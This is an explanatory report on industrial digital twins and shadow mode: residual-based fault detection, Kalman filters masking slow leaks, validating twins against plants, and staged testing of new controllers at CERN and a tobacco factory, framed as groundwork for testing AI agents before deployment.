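# Industrial digital twins in shadow mode, and whether the same method can test AI agents before deployment

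## Digital twins, replay and shadow mode: what the terms mean

A digital twin is a computer model of a particular physical system, such as a pump, a wind farm or a whole factory. Data from the system keeps the model up to date, and people or programs use it to predict what the system will do or to decide what to do with it. In shadow mode, engineers test a new system by running it on real inputs and logging its outputs without letting them take effect. The two are easy to combine, because a plant that already streams its sensor readings to a model can also stream them to software being tested.

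Suppose a controller in a chemical plant sets the steam valve on a heated tank every second, and the engineers have written a new one that they expect to waste less steam. Trying it on the tank could spoil a batch, or worse. Suppose also that a shop wants an AI agent to handle refund requests. An AI agent is a language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot, that works towards a goal over many steps by operating other software. An error could send money to the wrong person. Both the plant and the shop need a way to try a system under real conditions before letting it act.

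Some research already combines AI agents with digital twins. *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs* (2025) describes language-model agents for industrial control, with a digital twin that checks their control moves in real time. In *Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems* (2026), a language model experiments on a simulated system as a human would, trying different sets of parameters to find the best without the risks of experimenting on real equipment. Both use the twin as a simulator that responds to the agent, which a plant's recorded data cannot do. Much of the vocabulary below distinguishes between such uses of simulators and recorded data.

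### Model, shadow and twin

The idea of a digital twin is older than the term. According to Barbie and Hasselbring's *From Digital Twins to Digital Twin Prototypes* (2024), NASA built at least two identical capsules during the Apollo programme, kept one on Earth, and tried changes on it before sending instructions to the astronauts. Michael Grieves outlined a digital counterpart for manufactured products in 2002, and the term "digital twin" came out of NASA planning work around 2010.

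When Kritzinger, Karner and colleagues reviewed the field in *Digital Twin in manufacturing* (2018), they found no common understanding of the term "digital twin". They proposed three categories, based on whether data moves automatically between the physical object and the digital one, and in which direction. In a *digital model*, no data moves automatically either way. A *digital shadow* receives data automatically from the physical object but sends none back automatically. In a *digital twin*, data moves automatically in both directions, so a change in the digital object also changes the physical one. *Towards a Unifying Reference Model for Digital Twins of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) gives a car's computer-aided design drawing as an example of a digital model, and the dashboard that shows the car's speed and mileage as an example of a digital shadow.

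*The Digital Twin Landscape at the Crossroads of Predictive Maintenance, Machine Learning* (2022) explains that a shadow's return path is manual rather than automatic. For example, an engineer might read the shadow's forecast and then turn a valve. According to Barbie and Hasselbring, the original definitions of a digital twin, from Grieves and from NASA, included an automatic link only from the physical side to the digital side, so they describe a shadow by Kritzinger's test.

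The US National Academies' *Foundational Research Gaps and Future Directions for Digital Twins* (2024) defines the term differently. A digital twin is a set of "virtual information constructs" that imitates a system's structure, context and behaviour. It must also update dynamically with data from the system, be able to predict, and inform decisions that have value. The committee added that two-way interaction between the virtual and the physical is "central" to the concept. The path back to the physical system may be slow, however, and may run through a person. A wind farm's twin might adjust the turbines in real time, while an aircraft engine's twin might update after each flight and guide the next round of maintenance.

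The two standards disagree about a common case. Suppose a model of a pump takes in vibration readings all day and predicts that a bearing will fail within a month, and a mechanic replaces the bearing. The National Academies would call the model a digital twin, because its prediction informed a decision that changed the pump, while Kritzinger and colleagues would call it a digital shadow. *Introduction to Digital Twins for the Smart Grid* (Liu and David, 2026) relays a finer division. A *human-supervised* twin is able to control the plant but isn't permitted to, while a *human-actuated* twin has no means of control and issues work orders to people. Neither standard counts a model as a twin if it only monitors a plant and nobody acts on its output.

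Kritzinger and colleagues found in 2018 that literature on full twins was scarce. *Educational Case Studies*, a 2023 paper on building twins of production lines, reviewed related work and concluded that most papers claiming a digital twin had proposed only a shadow. Barbie and Hasselbring point out that ISO 23247, the international standard for twins in manufacturing, concentrates on monitoring and never mentions two-way communication. They also class the main cloud platforms for twins as tools for building shadows.

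The most detailed count comes from medicine. In *A scoping review of human digital twins in healthcare applications*, Tudor, Shargo and colleagues (2025) examined 149 studies that claimed to build or evaluate a digital twin of a patient or an organ. Eighteen met the National Academies' criteria. In 17 of those, a human carried out the recommendation. The other, a heart model that triggered a defibrillator, acted on the body automatically, so it is the only one of the 149 that Kritzinger's rule would count as a twin. Of the other 148, only 14 were shadows. The largest group, 56 studies, did not qualify as shadows because their personalised models neither updated dynamically nor supported any decision.

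By contrast, the review *Systems of Twinned Systems* (2025) classed 66 of its 80 studies as full digital twins and 6 as shadows. It covers systems built from several twins, a field that probably attracts researchers who want their twins to control something, so the figure may not apply to ordinary plant monitoring. Still, it shows that some people do design two-way twins.

A one-way link is often a deliberate choice. *Mathematical Modeling of a Cognitive Continuum Digital Shadow for Large-Scale, Cross-Facility Workflows* (2026) builds a shadow because cybersecurity makes control by the model very unlikely, though it still uses the word "twin". Liu and David complain that shadows are "generously labeled" as twins but concede that there is often little point in fighting an umbrella term. For practical reasons, this report also uses "digital twin" broadly, to mean any model of a particular physical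 system that is kept up to date with the system's data and used to make predictions or decisions. A "digital shadow" is a twin whose data flows only from the plant to the model.

### Live mirroring, replay and free simulation

"Replaying live data" can refer to three different arrangements, which a little notation helps distinguish. At time *t* the tank is in some state *x*ₜ (its temperature and level), the controller sends a command *u*ₜ (a valve position), and the sensors give a reading *y*ₜ. Leaving aside disturbances such as a cold night, the next state depends on the current state and the command, so *x*ₜ₊₁ = *f*(*x*ₜ, *u*ₜ). Nobody knows *f* exactly, so the twin contains an approximation of it.

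In **live mirroring**, the model receives each *u*ₜ and *y*ₜ as the plant produces them. Papers on the security of industrial systems call this replication mode, and *Towards Trusted and Intelligent Cyber-Physical Systems* (2021) stresses that it needs a constant connection, through sensor measurements, log files or network traffic. Mirroring can show whether the model agrees with the plant under current conditions, including the current raw materials and any late or missing readings. Fault detection uses the residual, which is the gap between reading and prediction. But live mirroring can't repeat a moment, and an uneventful week at the tank tests the model only on routine operation.

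In **replay**, the model or the software on trial receives the same kind of data from storage. Engineers can pause the record, run it faster than real time, or test ten versions of a program on data from the same incident. Replay is therefore better for comparing versions and for checking whether a monitor would have caught a known past fault. It cannot show how the tank would have responded to a different command, because the record only covers the commands that were actually given.

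An ocean-research project shows why developers replay recorded data. In *Prototyping Autonomous Robotic Networks on Different Layers of RAMI 4.0*, Barbie, Hasselbring and colleagues (2021) describe a measuring station that sits on the seafloor, as deep as 6,000 metres, for up to a year. Its underwater acoustic link carries about 64 bytes per second, which is too slow for full live mirroring. Only one developer at a time can test software on a twin connected to the real machine, a limit that would also apply on land. The team avoided both problems by replaying sensor data from past missions, which let each developer run a private copy of the twin. Barbie and colleagues acknowledge that emulating a lamp that turns on and off is simple but emulating how a milling drill behaves while drilling is hard, and that the software still needed a manual test on the final hardware before going into the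 water.

**Free simulation** starts from a given state and takes no further readings from the plant. The model computes each state from the previous one, under whatever commands the user chooses. The starting state can be invented, or it can be the tank's current state, copied from a twin that has been mirroring the tank. *Towards Situational Aware Cyber-Physical Systems* (2022) lists the uses as resetting and repeating a test under many conditions, looking for misconfigurations, and finding out what an attack or malfunction would do. Of the three arrangements, only free simulation can show what would have happened if the operator had opened the valve further.

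In free simulation, nothing corrects the model's errors. Suppose the model overestimates the tank's warming by 0.1 °C a minute. A mirroring twin that resets itself to each new reading is never more than about 0.1 °C out. After an hour of free simulation, the same model is 6 °C out if the errors add up. A model can therefore look very accurate when mirroring a running plant and still predict poorly what would happen under other commands.

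These arrangements don't match Kritzinger's categories one to one. *Online Simulation at Machine Level* (2024) notes that the same simulation code is only a digital model when it runs offline, but can count as a twin when it runs alongside the plant and feeds data back. *A Needle in a Haystack* (Weber, Thiem and Konigorski, 2021) proposes a mixture of replay and simulation for self-driving cars. Recorded traffic plays back as it happened until the automated car deviates significantly from what the human driver did. From then on, simulated road users replace the recorded ones and react to the car.

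### Shadow mode, open loop and closed loop

In shadow mode, the system under test (the *candidate*) runs alongside the system or person now doing the job (the *incumbent*). Both receive the same real inputs, but only the incumbent's outputs take effect.

A household thermostat can illustrate shadow mode. The old thermostat turns the boiler on when the room falls to 20 °C. The owner mounts a new one beside it, set to turn on at 19 °C, and connects it to a laptop instead of the boiler. The new thermostat measures the room temperature all winter, and the laptop logs every command. This is shadow mode, and it is also *open loop*, meaning that the tested system's outputs do not affect its later inputs. Here, the old thermostat still controls the boiler. If the owner then connects the new thermostat to the boiler, it runs in *closed loop*, and each command affects the temperature it measures next.

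The log in this example would be misleading. The old thermostat never lets the room cool to 19 °C, so the new one never calls for heat and appears to cut the gas bill to zero. The log is accurate and the new thermostat works, but the old thermostat was heating the room throughout.

The candidate computes a command *a*ₜ from the readings so far, while the plant still receives the incumbent's command *u*ₜ. Closing the loop means setting *u*ₜ = *a*ₜ. An engineer can do that on the real plant or in a *reactive simulator*, a simulated environment that responds to the candidate's commands. A candidate that receives only mirrored or replayed readings is always in open loop.

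*EDGAR* (2023) describes a research car with a physical switch for shadow mode. In one of its four driving modes, called measurement driving, the sensors and computers are on but every link to the steering, brakes and accelerator is electronically cut. The car can then record data or run its driving software in "ghost mode". A separate mode lets the software control the car on public roads, within limits on speed and acceleration and with a safety driver who can override it.

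Shadow mode can be used to select data as well as to decide whether to approve a candidate. *An Overview about Emerging Technologies of Autonomous Driving* (2023) credits Tesla as the first company to explicitly propose it for mass-produced cars, as a way to pick out driving situations worth sending back for training. Despite the name, shadow mode need not involve a digital shadow, which is a model of a plant. The new thermostat in shadow mode is disconnected from the boiler and does not model anything.

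### Agents, tool calls and trajectories

A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. It becomes an agent when a surrounding program, often called a harness or scaffold, lets it use tools such as databases, web browsers or control software. A *tool call* is output in a fixed format that names a tool and gives the values it needs, such as a customer's order number. The harness carries out the call and adds the result to the model's input. The model then produces its next output, which may be another call, and the cycle repeats until the task ends.

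In a refund case, a customer might write that a kettle arrived broken. The agent verifies the customer's identity with a tool, looks up the refund policy, calls the payment tool with an amount, receives a confirmation, and writes a reply. The full sequence of inputs, tool calls and tool results is the *trajectory*. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from January 2026, uses the word for the complete record of one attempt at a task and separates that record from the outcome. If an agent says it has booked a flight, the outcome is whether the airline's database contains a reservation. Anthropic also notes that a test of an agent always tests the model and its harness together, so the shop's candidate is the pair of them.

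Shadow testing of agents is already an established practice. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, recommends it to developers as the top layer of testing. A new version runs alongside the current one on a copy of the real traffic, but customers never receive the new version's responses. The test is meant to catch behaviour that a staging environment, a test copy of the live system, cannot reproduce.

Plants and software companies use similar names for tests of quite different systems. The systems differ most in whether their outputs can change their later inputs once they are in service.

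| System under test | Inputs | Outputs | Can its outputs change its later inputs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The twin's own model | Sensor readings and the commands sent to the plant | Predicted readings | No, unless someone acts on the predictions |
| A fault monitor | Sensor readings, or their differences from the model's predictions | Alarms | Only through a person or program that acts on an alarm |
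| A controller | Sensor readings and targets | Commands to valves, motors or heaters | Yes, usually at every step |
| An AI agent | Instructions, messages and tool results | Text and tool calls | Yes, from its first tool call |

*Independence of inputs* means that the recorded inputs would have been the same if the candidate had been in charge. This is usually safe to assume for the model and the monitor, but the controller and the agent both break it. A controller's commands change the temperature, and therefore its readings, but the readings always come from the same thermometer. An agent's calls also determine which information it receives. If the agent looks up the customer's order history where the incumbent looked up the refund policy, its next input is a different document, even though neither lookup changed anything in the shop.

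## How a twin running beside a plant detects faults

A twin that monitors a plant detects faults from the residual, which is the gap between a sensor's reading and the model's prediction. A large or lasting residual suggests that something is wrong. Some machines carry two sensors for the same quantity so that each can check the other. Mertens and Denil (2025) explain in *Reusing Model Validation Methods for the Continuous Validation of Digital Twins* that a model can replace the second sensor, an approach engineers call *analytical redundancy*.

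### From a reading to an alarm

Consider a water tank with a floor area of 2 square metres, flow meters on its inlet and outlet pipes, and a level sensor. Write *y* for the level that the sensor reads and *ŷ* for the level that the twin predicts. Each second, the twin reads the two flows and updates its prediction:

*ŷ*ₜ₊₁ = *ŷ*ₜ + (inflow − outflow) / 2

Here the level is in metres and the flows are in cubic metres per second. The residual is *r* = *y* − *ŷ*. In a healthy tank, it stays near zero and varies only because of sensor noise. The monitor raises an alarm when the residual passes a threshold in either direction.

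The twin needs the flows as well as the level, because a control system can hide a fault. Suppose a controller keeps the tank at 1 metre. If the tank leaks, the controller opens the inlet valve to make up the loss, so the level stays at 1 metre and a simple low-level alarm never goes off. But the twin's prediction includes the extra inflow, so it rises above the real level, and the residual grows just as it would without the controller.

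Modeling a tank takes one line of arithmetic, but for more complicated equipment, engineers usually write equations from physics and fit the unknown constants to data. In *Digital Twin Enabled Smart Control Engineering as an Industrial AI*, Viola and Chen (2020) did this for a small heating and cooling device. A search algorithm adjusted the constants until the twin's inputs and outputs matched the recorded ones, and the twin then ran in parallel with the device.

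An alarm does not identify the fault. For that, engineers compare several residuals, since each fault tends to disturb a different set of them. *Attributing Sensor Deviations to Degradation, Weather, or Attack in Oilfield Digital Twins* (2026) describes this as isolating faults "by their signature across residuals". Suppose the tank also has a pressure gauge at the bottom, which measures the weight of the water:

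| Fault | Level residual | Pressure residual |
|---|---|---|
| The tank leaks | Falls steadily | Falls steadily |
| The level sensor drifts low | Falls steadily | Stays near zero |
| The inlet meter reads too high | Falls steadily | Falls steadily |

The pressure gauge can distinguish a leak from a bad level sensor, but not from a bad inlet meter, because with either fault the tank holds less water than the twin predicts. An operator could close the inlet valve and see whether the level keeps dropping, but a twin that only receives data has to wait until someone closes the valve for another reason. An attacker can also defeat the comparison by altering several readings in a way that is consistent with the model, so that no residual appears.

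The twin does all this without sending anything to the plant. In the architecture that Mertens and Denil propose, a digital shadow needs only the part that logs data. They built a laboratory model of a harbour crane whose motor controllers sent measurements and received commands over separate connections, so logging took no bandwidth from control. The crane's twin was more than a shadow, because the controller also used it to plan movements. If a pure shadow crashes or makes bad predictions, operators get a false alarm or no alarm, but the failure does not move the plant's valves.

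Adding sensors can still disturb the equipment slightly. To measure the angle of the crane's rope, Mertens and Denil had to touch the rope with thin needles designed to affect its swing as little as possible. A false alarm can also lead people to stop a healthy plant.

### A leak of two litres a second

Suppose the tank starts to leak 2 litres (0.002 cubic metres) a second. Because its cross-section is 2 square metres, the level drops a further 1 mm below the prediction each second. The sensor noise has a standard deviation of 0.02 metres, and the engineers have set the threshold at three times that, 0.06 metres. The mean residual reaches the threshold after a minute, when 120 litres have escaped. A leak a tenth as fast takes ten minutes to reach the threshold, by which time the tank has also lost 120 litres.

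The threshold of three standard deviations produces a lot of false alarms. If the noise follows a normal distribution and each reading is independent of the last, about 0.27% of readings from a healthy tank will exceed it. At one reading a second, or 86,400 a day, that is about 230 false alarms a day.

One remedy is to raise an alarm only after three exceedances in a row. The chance of that at any given second is 0.0027 cubed, or about two in a hundred million, so false alarms drop to roughly one every year and a half.

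Waiting for three readings in a row delays the alarm. If a single reading can trigger it, noise usually pushes one over the threshold well before the mean gets there, and half of all such leaks would set off the alarm within about 31 seconds. Requiring three in a row doubles that to about 62 seconds. The extra half minute hardly matters for a water tank, but it might for an overheating reactor.

These figures depend on both assumptions about the noise, and either can be wrong in a real plant. If the water sloshes for five seconds after a pump starts, several successive readings are wrong together, and the three-in-a-row rule helps much less. The noise may also not follow a normal distribution. *High-Dimensional Statistical Process Control via Manifold Fitting and Learning* (2025) tested several monitoring methods on the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated chemical plant used as a benchmark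 since 1993. The residuals were normal for the simplest method, which is linear, but not for the nonlinear ones.

Engineers can avoid the assumptions by setting the threshold from healthy data. Mertens and Denil ran their crane normally ten times and used the largest error as the limit. This is easy to automate, but ten runs is a small sample. If normal runs are statistically alike, the eleventh has a one in eleven chance of producing a larger error than the previous ten and raising a false alarm.

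In *Batch Distillation Data for Developing Machine Learning Anomaly Detection Methods* (2025), researchers deliberately disturbed a working distillation plant and recorded the results. They call the first part of each disturbance the "blind phase", when the fault has begun but no effect is visible in the sensor data. Adjusting the alarm threshold cannot shorten this part of the detection delay, though better sensors might.

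### How a self-correcting model can hide a slow fault

So far the twin has calculated the level from the flows alone, but it can't do that for long. If the inlet meter reads 0.1 litres a second too high, the predicted level drifts upwards by 0.05 mm a second, and a healthy tank sets off the alarm in 20 minutes. Most twins therefore use the sensor readings to correct their predictions as they go, a method called state estimation.

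The standard method is the Kalman filter. Each second it makes a prediction as before, then moves part of the way towards the new reading:

corrected level = predicted level + *K* × (reading − predicted level)

The next prediction starts from the corrected level. The filter calculates the gain *K*, which lies between 0 and 1, from the model's uncertainty and the sensor's noise. A noisy sensor gives a low gain, so the twin relies more on its own prediction. The residual is the term in brackets, the gap before correction.

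The filter corrects for a leak as it does for any other prediction error. Every second, the leak adds 1 mm to the gap and the correction removes a fraction *K* of it. The gap stops growing when these amounts are equal, at 1 mm divided by *K*. If the gain *K* is 0.1, the mean residual settles at 10 mm, a sixth of the threshold, so the tank could lose 7,200 litres an hour for days without setting off the three-in-a-row alarm.

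A lower gain would work better. At 0.01, the residual rises toward 100 mm and crosses the threshold after about a minute and a half, while the residual from the meter's small error settles at a harmless 5 mm. The engineers could also test the average of the last 60 residuals, which reduces the noise to about 3 mm, so a steady 10 mm offset stands out. Neither remedy can distinguish a very slow leak from an equally small meter error.

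The problem is worse if the twin also adjusts its constants. Suppose it includes an unknown outflow and estimates its size from the data. Once the estimate reaches 2 litres a second, the predictions become accurate again and the residual returns to zero. The leak now shows up in the estimate instead, so the monitor needs an alarm on that number too.

Sudden faults are easier to detect because the filter has no time to adapt to them. Mertens and Denil cite a project in which a Kalman filter detected that someone had opened the lid of an incubator.

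### What monitors have caught in real and simulated plants

*Experience from implementing digital twins for maintenance in industrial processes* (Hassan, Svadling and Björsell, 2023) reports one of the few tests on naturally occurring faults. The team compared twins of machines and tools in the steel industry with the maintenance log over 18 months. The machines were old and poorly documented, so the team fitted fairly simple equations to data from periods of good production. A deviation from the twin therefore meant that the machine was not behaving as it would in good condition.

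The twins detected 33 of the 46 relevant events in the log. Across several hundred units, they raised only one alarm that matched nothing in the log. They also reacted ten times when an operator had harmlessly changed a machine's settings. Hassan and colleagues argue that these reactions should count as false alarms, because no machine needed maintenance. On that count, 33 of 44 detections, or three in four, were useful.

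In one of these cases, an operator changed three settings on a machine. The gap between machine and twin rose after the first two changes, rose further after the third, and fell back in steps as the operator reversed them. The change was real, but the twin had no data on the settings, so an adjustment looked the same as wear. Maintenance caused similar trouble, partly because crews sometimes recorded emergency repairs several days late. Hassan and colleagues suggest feeding the settings into the twin, keeping a separate twin for each combination of settings, or pausing the monitor when someone changes one.

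Hydropower offers more typical evidence. In *A Fault Detection Framework Based on Data-Driven Digital Shadows*, Michalski, Melani and colleagues (2024) derived a system of equations from monitoring data and linked it in real time to SCADA, the supervisory software that operators use to monitor and control a plant. They report that this digital shadow detected faults accurately in two case studies, one using synthetic data and the other a simulated database of a working generating unit. The results support the method's logic, but they don't show how often it would miss a fault in a real turbine or how operators' adjustments would affect it.

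The Tennessee Eastman benchmark is also simulated, but it lets researchers compare methods on the same 20 faults. In *Spatiotemporal Graph Neural Networks for Fault Detection and Structural Learning*, Ammar Khodja, Voisin and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network on 400 fault-free runs to reconstruct the latest sensor values from recent ones. They used the reconstruction error as the residual. The method's average ROC-AUC over all 20 faults was 0.77, compared with 0.5 for guessing. ROC-AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen faulty stretch of data produces a larger error than a randomly chosen healthy one.

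Scores varied widely between faults. The score was 0.93 for random variation in the temperature of the condenser's cooling water, but 0.50, no better than chance, for a step change in the temperature of one feed. Specialists widely regard that feed fault and two others as undetectable, and most studies leave them out. Without those three, the average rises to 0.82. Published averages on this benchmark are therefore hard to compare unless they cover the same faults.

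A sudden change in the temperature of the reactor's cooling water scored only 0.52, though this fault ought to be easy to detect. *Comparative Performance of Machine Learning Architectures for Fault Detection and Diagnosis* (Ammar Khodja, Voisin and colleagues, 2026) compares five simpler methods and reports that a plain three-standard-deviation limit on each sensor handled the same fault with 87% accuracy. A set of linear equations, each predicting one sensor from all the others, reached 99.7%. The two papers use different measures, but the gap is too large for that to explain all of it.

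A likely cause is that the average of each two-and-a-half-hour window is subtracted from the neural network's data. This removes a change that happens once and then persists, much as the Kalman filter's corrections hid the leak. The team did not test this explanation, but the other scores fit it. Six of the seven step changes scored 0.70 or less, while four of the five random variations scored about 0.9.

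The simpler methods also did poorly on some faults. For a step change in the condenser's cooling water, accuracy ranged from 16% to 99.7% depending on the method. Even the linear equations, the best overall, were less than 80% accurate on five of the 17 faults reported.

Isolation has also worked well on this benchmark, at least for a few faults. *LaplaceDiag* (2026) estimates how strongly each valve affects the plant's readings and looks for a valve whose effect has changed. It was tested on a loss of feed pressure, which the plant's controls offset by adjusting a valve, and on a defective cooling valve. The method picked the right valve in 248 of 249 cases of pressure loss and in all 249 cases of the defective cooling valve. Each set of 249 cases came from 83 recordings run through three versions of the model, so it amounts to far fewer than 249 independent tests. Each diagnosis also used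 19.2 hours of data, which is fine for planning a repair but too slow for an emergency.

Ammar Khodja and colleagues expect fault detection to be harder on real pilot plants than on the benchmark, because researchers change a pilot plant's operating conditions on purpose and its records usually don't mark which periods were faulty. The first problem also arose in the steel study, with the operators' settings.

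### Injected faults as test material

Developers rely on injected faults because, as Viola and Chen note, causing failures in real equipment is risky and expensive. Injecting faults also gives them an exact record of what went wrong and when, which real faults rarely provide. Developers can use that record to measure detection delay.

In a simulator, developers can isolate a fault's effect completely. *An Intelligent Fault Diagnosis Method for General Aviation Aircraft* (2026) describes pairs of simulated flights with the same target altitude, target speed and random seed. Only one flight in each pair has a fault, so any difference between their sensor readings is due to the fault. This difference is an ideal residual, without noise or modelling error. Operators cannot obtain one from a real aircraft, so a detector that does well on simulated pairs still has to be tested on imperfect data.

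The distillation project disturbed real equipment. For most of these experiments, the team ran a matching experiment without a fault. An expert who knew the plant later went through the readings and marked when each disturbance became visible. According to *Automated Batch Distillation Process Simulation for a Large Hybrid Dataset* (2026), the simulation can imitate a disturbance if its cause is known and amounts to a changed control setting, as with altered heating or pressure, or a leak. A library of simulated faults will therefore contain mostly faults with simple, known causes.

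Oil wells show how much developers may have to rely on simulation. *3W Dataset 2.0.0* (2025) is a public collection from the Brazilian oil company Petrobras, with data from 42 real wells between 2011 and 2023. It has 594 real examples of normal operation but only 6 of a sudden blockage in the production choke, the valve that regulates a well's output. It also includes 215 simulated blockages. For some events, experts also drew the expected sensor curves on paper, and software digitised them.

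The simulated examples all come from one model of one well, and they contain no noise, missing values or frozen sensors. The simulation represents the growth of hydrates, ice-like solids that can block a pipe, as a valve that closes at a steady rate. A detector could learn to recognise the steadily closing valve and then miss a hydrate that forms at an uneven rate. The developers would have to test it on the 14 real cases of hydrates in production lines to find out.

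### Checking the twin against the plant

A residual shows only that the plant and the model differ, and the model may be wrong. In the crane experiment, for example, Mertens and Denil wanted to imitate worn bearings, which would slow the crane's cart. They tried tightening the cart's adjustment screws but could not reproduce the tightness consistently, so they left the crane unchanged and raised the model's top speed by 2% to 20%. As with worn bearings, the real cart then moved more slowly than the twin predicted.

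They compared five ways of measuring the disagreement. All five had worked in a simulated test with a different fault, a rope of the wrong length, but that proved a poor guide to which would work on the real crane. There, the average relative error in the cart's position revealed a speed difference of only 2%, while the root-mean-square error, a standard measure of typical error size, needed a difference of 10%. Another of the five often stayed below its threshold even for large differences.

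Models also go out of date. *Indolence Is Fatal* (Marquardt, Cleophas and Morgan, 2021) simulated both a production line and its digital shadow, which gave control over every difference between the two. When the two matched, the shadow's queue lengths were off by about 1%. When a worker left one station in the "real" line and the shadow did not include the change, the error in one queue exceeded 65%. A late update to the shadow brought that error back below 2%.

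Another mismatch was harder to find. Marquardt and colleagues gave one station the same average working speed in the line and in the shadow, but a different spread of speeds. A statistical test on the queue lengths found no significant difference, even though the shadow was wrong about how that station worked.

Because of such changes, the National Academies want engineers to validate a twin continually by comparing its predictions with reality. They argue that validation must adapt when the plant, the model, the data or the decision at hand changes, and that engineers should build it into the twin from the start. They also report a view raised in several of their information-gathering sessions, that there is currently more publicity about digital twins than evidence of their success.

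*Online Validation of Digital Twins for Manufacturing Systems* (Lugaresi, Gangemi and colleagues, 2023) proposes a way to check a digital twin against its factory while production continues. The method compares sequences from the plant and the model, such as the times between finished parts leaving a station. In the first stage, the model receives the processing times recorded at the real stations. If its output still differs from the plant's, its logic must be wrong, perhaps because it has the wrong number of pallets in circulation. In the second stage, the model generates its own processing times, which tests its statistical assumptions.

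The team tried three measures of similarity, each running from 0 to 1. One finds the longest series of events that occur in both sequences in the same order and at nearly the same times, then divides its length by the length of the shorter sequence. Another, called dynamic time warping, stretches and compresses the sequences to align them as closely as possible, then measures the remaining difference.

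In this study the "plant" was also a simulation, a loop of five stations, and the team deliberately introduced errors into the model. The measures responded to a wrong average processing time at the bottleneck station. They did not respond significantly to a wrong spread of processing times, even when the spread was twice the correct value, and they could miss an error at a station that wasn't the bottleneck. They also don't identify the cause of a mismatch. To set the threshold, Lugaresi and colleagues suggest finding the highest similarity that a valid model achieves on historical data and allowing a drop of, for example, 5%. They say the threshold needs revising as new data comes in.

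Mertens and Denil decided against time warping for their crane because it would line up the predicted and measured swings and hide any delay between them. In a factory, it may not matter if a part leaves a few seconds late, but if the crane's load swings later than predicted, the model may have the wrong rope length.

*Automated and Systematic Digital Twins Testing for Industrial Processes* (Ma, Younis and colleagues, 2023) describes a test on live production data from a Swedish forging plant. The twin models a furnace that heats steel bars as they move through a row of electric coils. The testing software takes a snapshot of the line's power, temperatures, bar position and speed. The twin starts from that snapshot and runs the simulation for the time the bar needs to reach its next recorded position. The software then compares the result with a second snapshot. Each snapshot is a test case,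 and the twin fails if the difference exceeds a set limit.

The twin estimated the bars' positions to within about 3 mm. Its temperature estimates were less consistently accurate. At one sensor in the first heating zone, about 85% of the errors during normal production lay between −4 and 5 °C. That share fell to 65% in holding mode, when the furnace runs at lower power and the bars move slowly back and forth. At a sensor in the second zone, errors during normal production ranged from −70 to 30 °C, with a cluster around −45 °C.

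Ma and colleagues treat these gaps as evidence of faults in the twin, but they also list other possible causes. The power may have changed between two snapshots, and the twin would not have accounted for that. Some real sensors may be badly calibrated. The twin also ignores heat conduction inside the bar, while the sensors measure only the surface. A single temperature error does not show which of these explanations is right.

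The snapshot method also tests only short predictions, because the twin restarts from real data each time, as it does in live mirroring. The plant's engineers use the twin to train a controller too, which requires it to stay accurate over much longer periods.

Once engineers decide that the twin is wrong, they can refit it. Mertens and Denil had an algorithm estimate the cart's top speed from the recorded runs. The estimates averaged 0.279 or 0.294 metres a second, depending on the starting guess, while the measured speed was 0.282.

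Recalibrating the twin is dangerous if the fault is in the plant. In one of the steel machines that Hassan and colleagues studied, a crew installed a replacement part that did not fit properly, and the gap between the machine and its twin widened. If the engineers had recalibrated the twin then, it would have treated the bad part as normal, and the alarm would have stopped. Hassan and colleagues recommend checking new parts for defects before updating the twin.

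## How plants test a new controller before it takes over

A controller's commands change its later readings, so a log of the commands it would have sent doesn't show whether they would have worked. Engineers at CERN and Hitachi therefore also ran their new controllers against models that respond to commands. CERN kept its old controls as a fallback when the new ones went live, and Hitachi plans to do the same.

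The controllers in the next three cases use *model predictive control*. Each contains a small model of the plant, which it uses at every step to work out the series of commands that should give the best result over the coming minutes or hours. It sends only the first command, then repeats the calculation when new readings arrive. Testing such a controller in simulation normally requires a second model to stand in for the plant. If the two models are the same, the test can't expose errors in the controller's predictions.

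### Closing the loop on a model first

*Virtual Commissioning for Advanced Control* (Schofield, 2023) describes how CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, tested a new controller for an air handling unit, which ventilates a building. The unit's controller sets the air dampers, the fan speed, and the heating and cooling coils. The old controls were PID loops, the standard industrial type, which steer each reading towards a fixed target. The new controller can let the room temperature vary between 15 and 24 °C, and it uses a weather forecast to plan the cheapest way to stay in that range.

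The calculation is too demanding for the programmable logic controller (PLC), the industrial computer that runs the unit. CERN therefore runs it on a separate server, which exchanges readings and commands with the PLC over a network. The team had more to test than the control method, because the network link, the new logic in the PLC or the operators' screens could fail even if every command was sensible.

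The team first connected the controller's code directly to a detailed simulation of the ventilation system. They then added the PLC to the loop to test the link and the changes to the PLC's logic. In the third step, shadow mode, the controller received data from the PLC in the working building but sent no commands back. In the last step, live data from the building drove the simulation, and the controller ran in closed loop with it.

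The last step gives the controller real inputs but simulates the effects of its actions. The outdoor temperature can come from a real sensor because the dampers don't affect the weather, but the room temperature has to come from the model because it depends on how the controller sets the dampers. This tests the controller in real weather, though the measure of how well it cools the room is only as accurate as the simulation.

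In mid-September 2023, the new controller took over one of the building's two air handling units, while the other kept its existing controls. The new controller was running less than two hours after the team began installing it. That excludes the time spent building the simulation and the lab replica of the control system, which Schofield does not give. The old PID controls stayed in the PLC as a fallback. A watchdog in the PLC checks that the new controller is still working, and the PLC continually calculates the values it needs to switch between the two controllers without a jump in the commands.

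CERN kept the lab setup after the switch, and the team tests every change to the controller there before installing it, so the tests don't disturb the building. Some live data still feeds the simulation. Schofield reports that the controller had run almost 100% of the time since deployment. But the presentation dates from 7 October, about three weeks after the switch, so the record covers neither a summer nor a winter. Schofield also doesn't give a measured energy saving.

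### Comparing commands one step at a time

A factory can't follow CERN's steps without a trustworthy simulation. Wu, Cao and Cao (2025), in *Online Learning Control Strategies for Industrial Processes*, faced this problem at a cigarette factory, with a rotating drum that uses steam and water to loosen and moisten dried tobacco. They had several months of production data, but any simulation they built would have come from the same data as the controller's own model. Live experiments were often infeasible too, because raw tobacco varies from batch to batch and the factory has strict safety and quality limits.

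Their solution, which they call "advisor mode", runs the controller through the record of a finished batch. At each step, the controller reads the recorded state *x*ₜ and recommends a command *a*ₜ. Its own model, *f̂*, then predicts the result:

*x̂*ₜ₊₁ = *f̂*(*x*ₜ, *a*ₜ)

The next step starts from the recorded state *x*ₜ₊₁, which resulted from the factory's command *u*ₜ, rather than from this prediction. Advisor mode therefore predicts the effect of one action at a time and never produces a whole alternative run.

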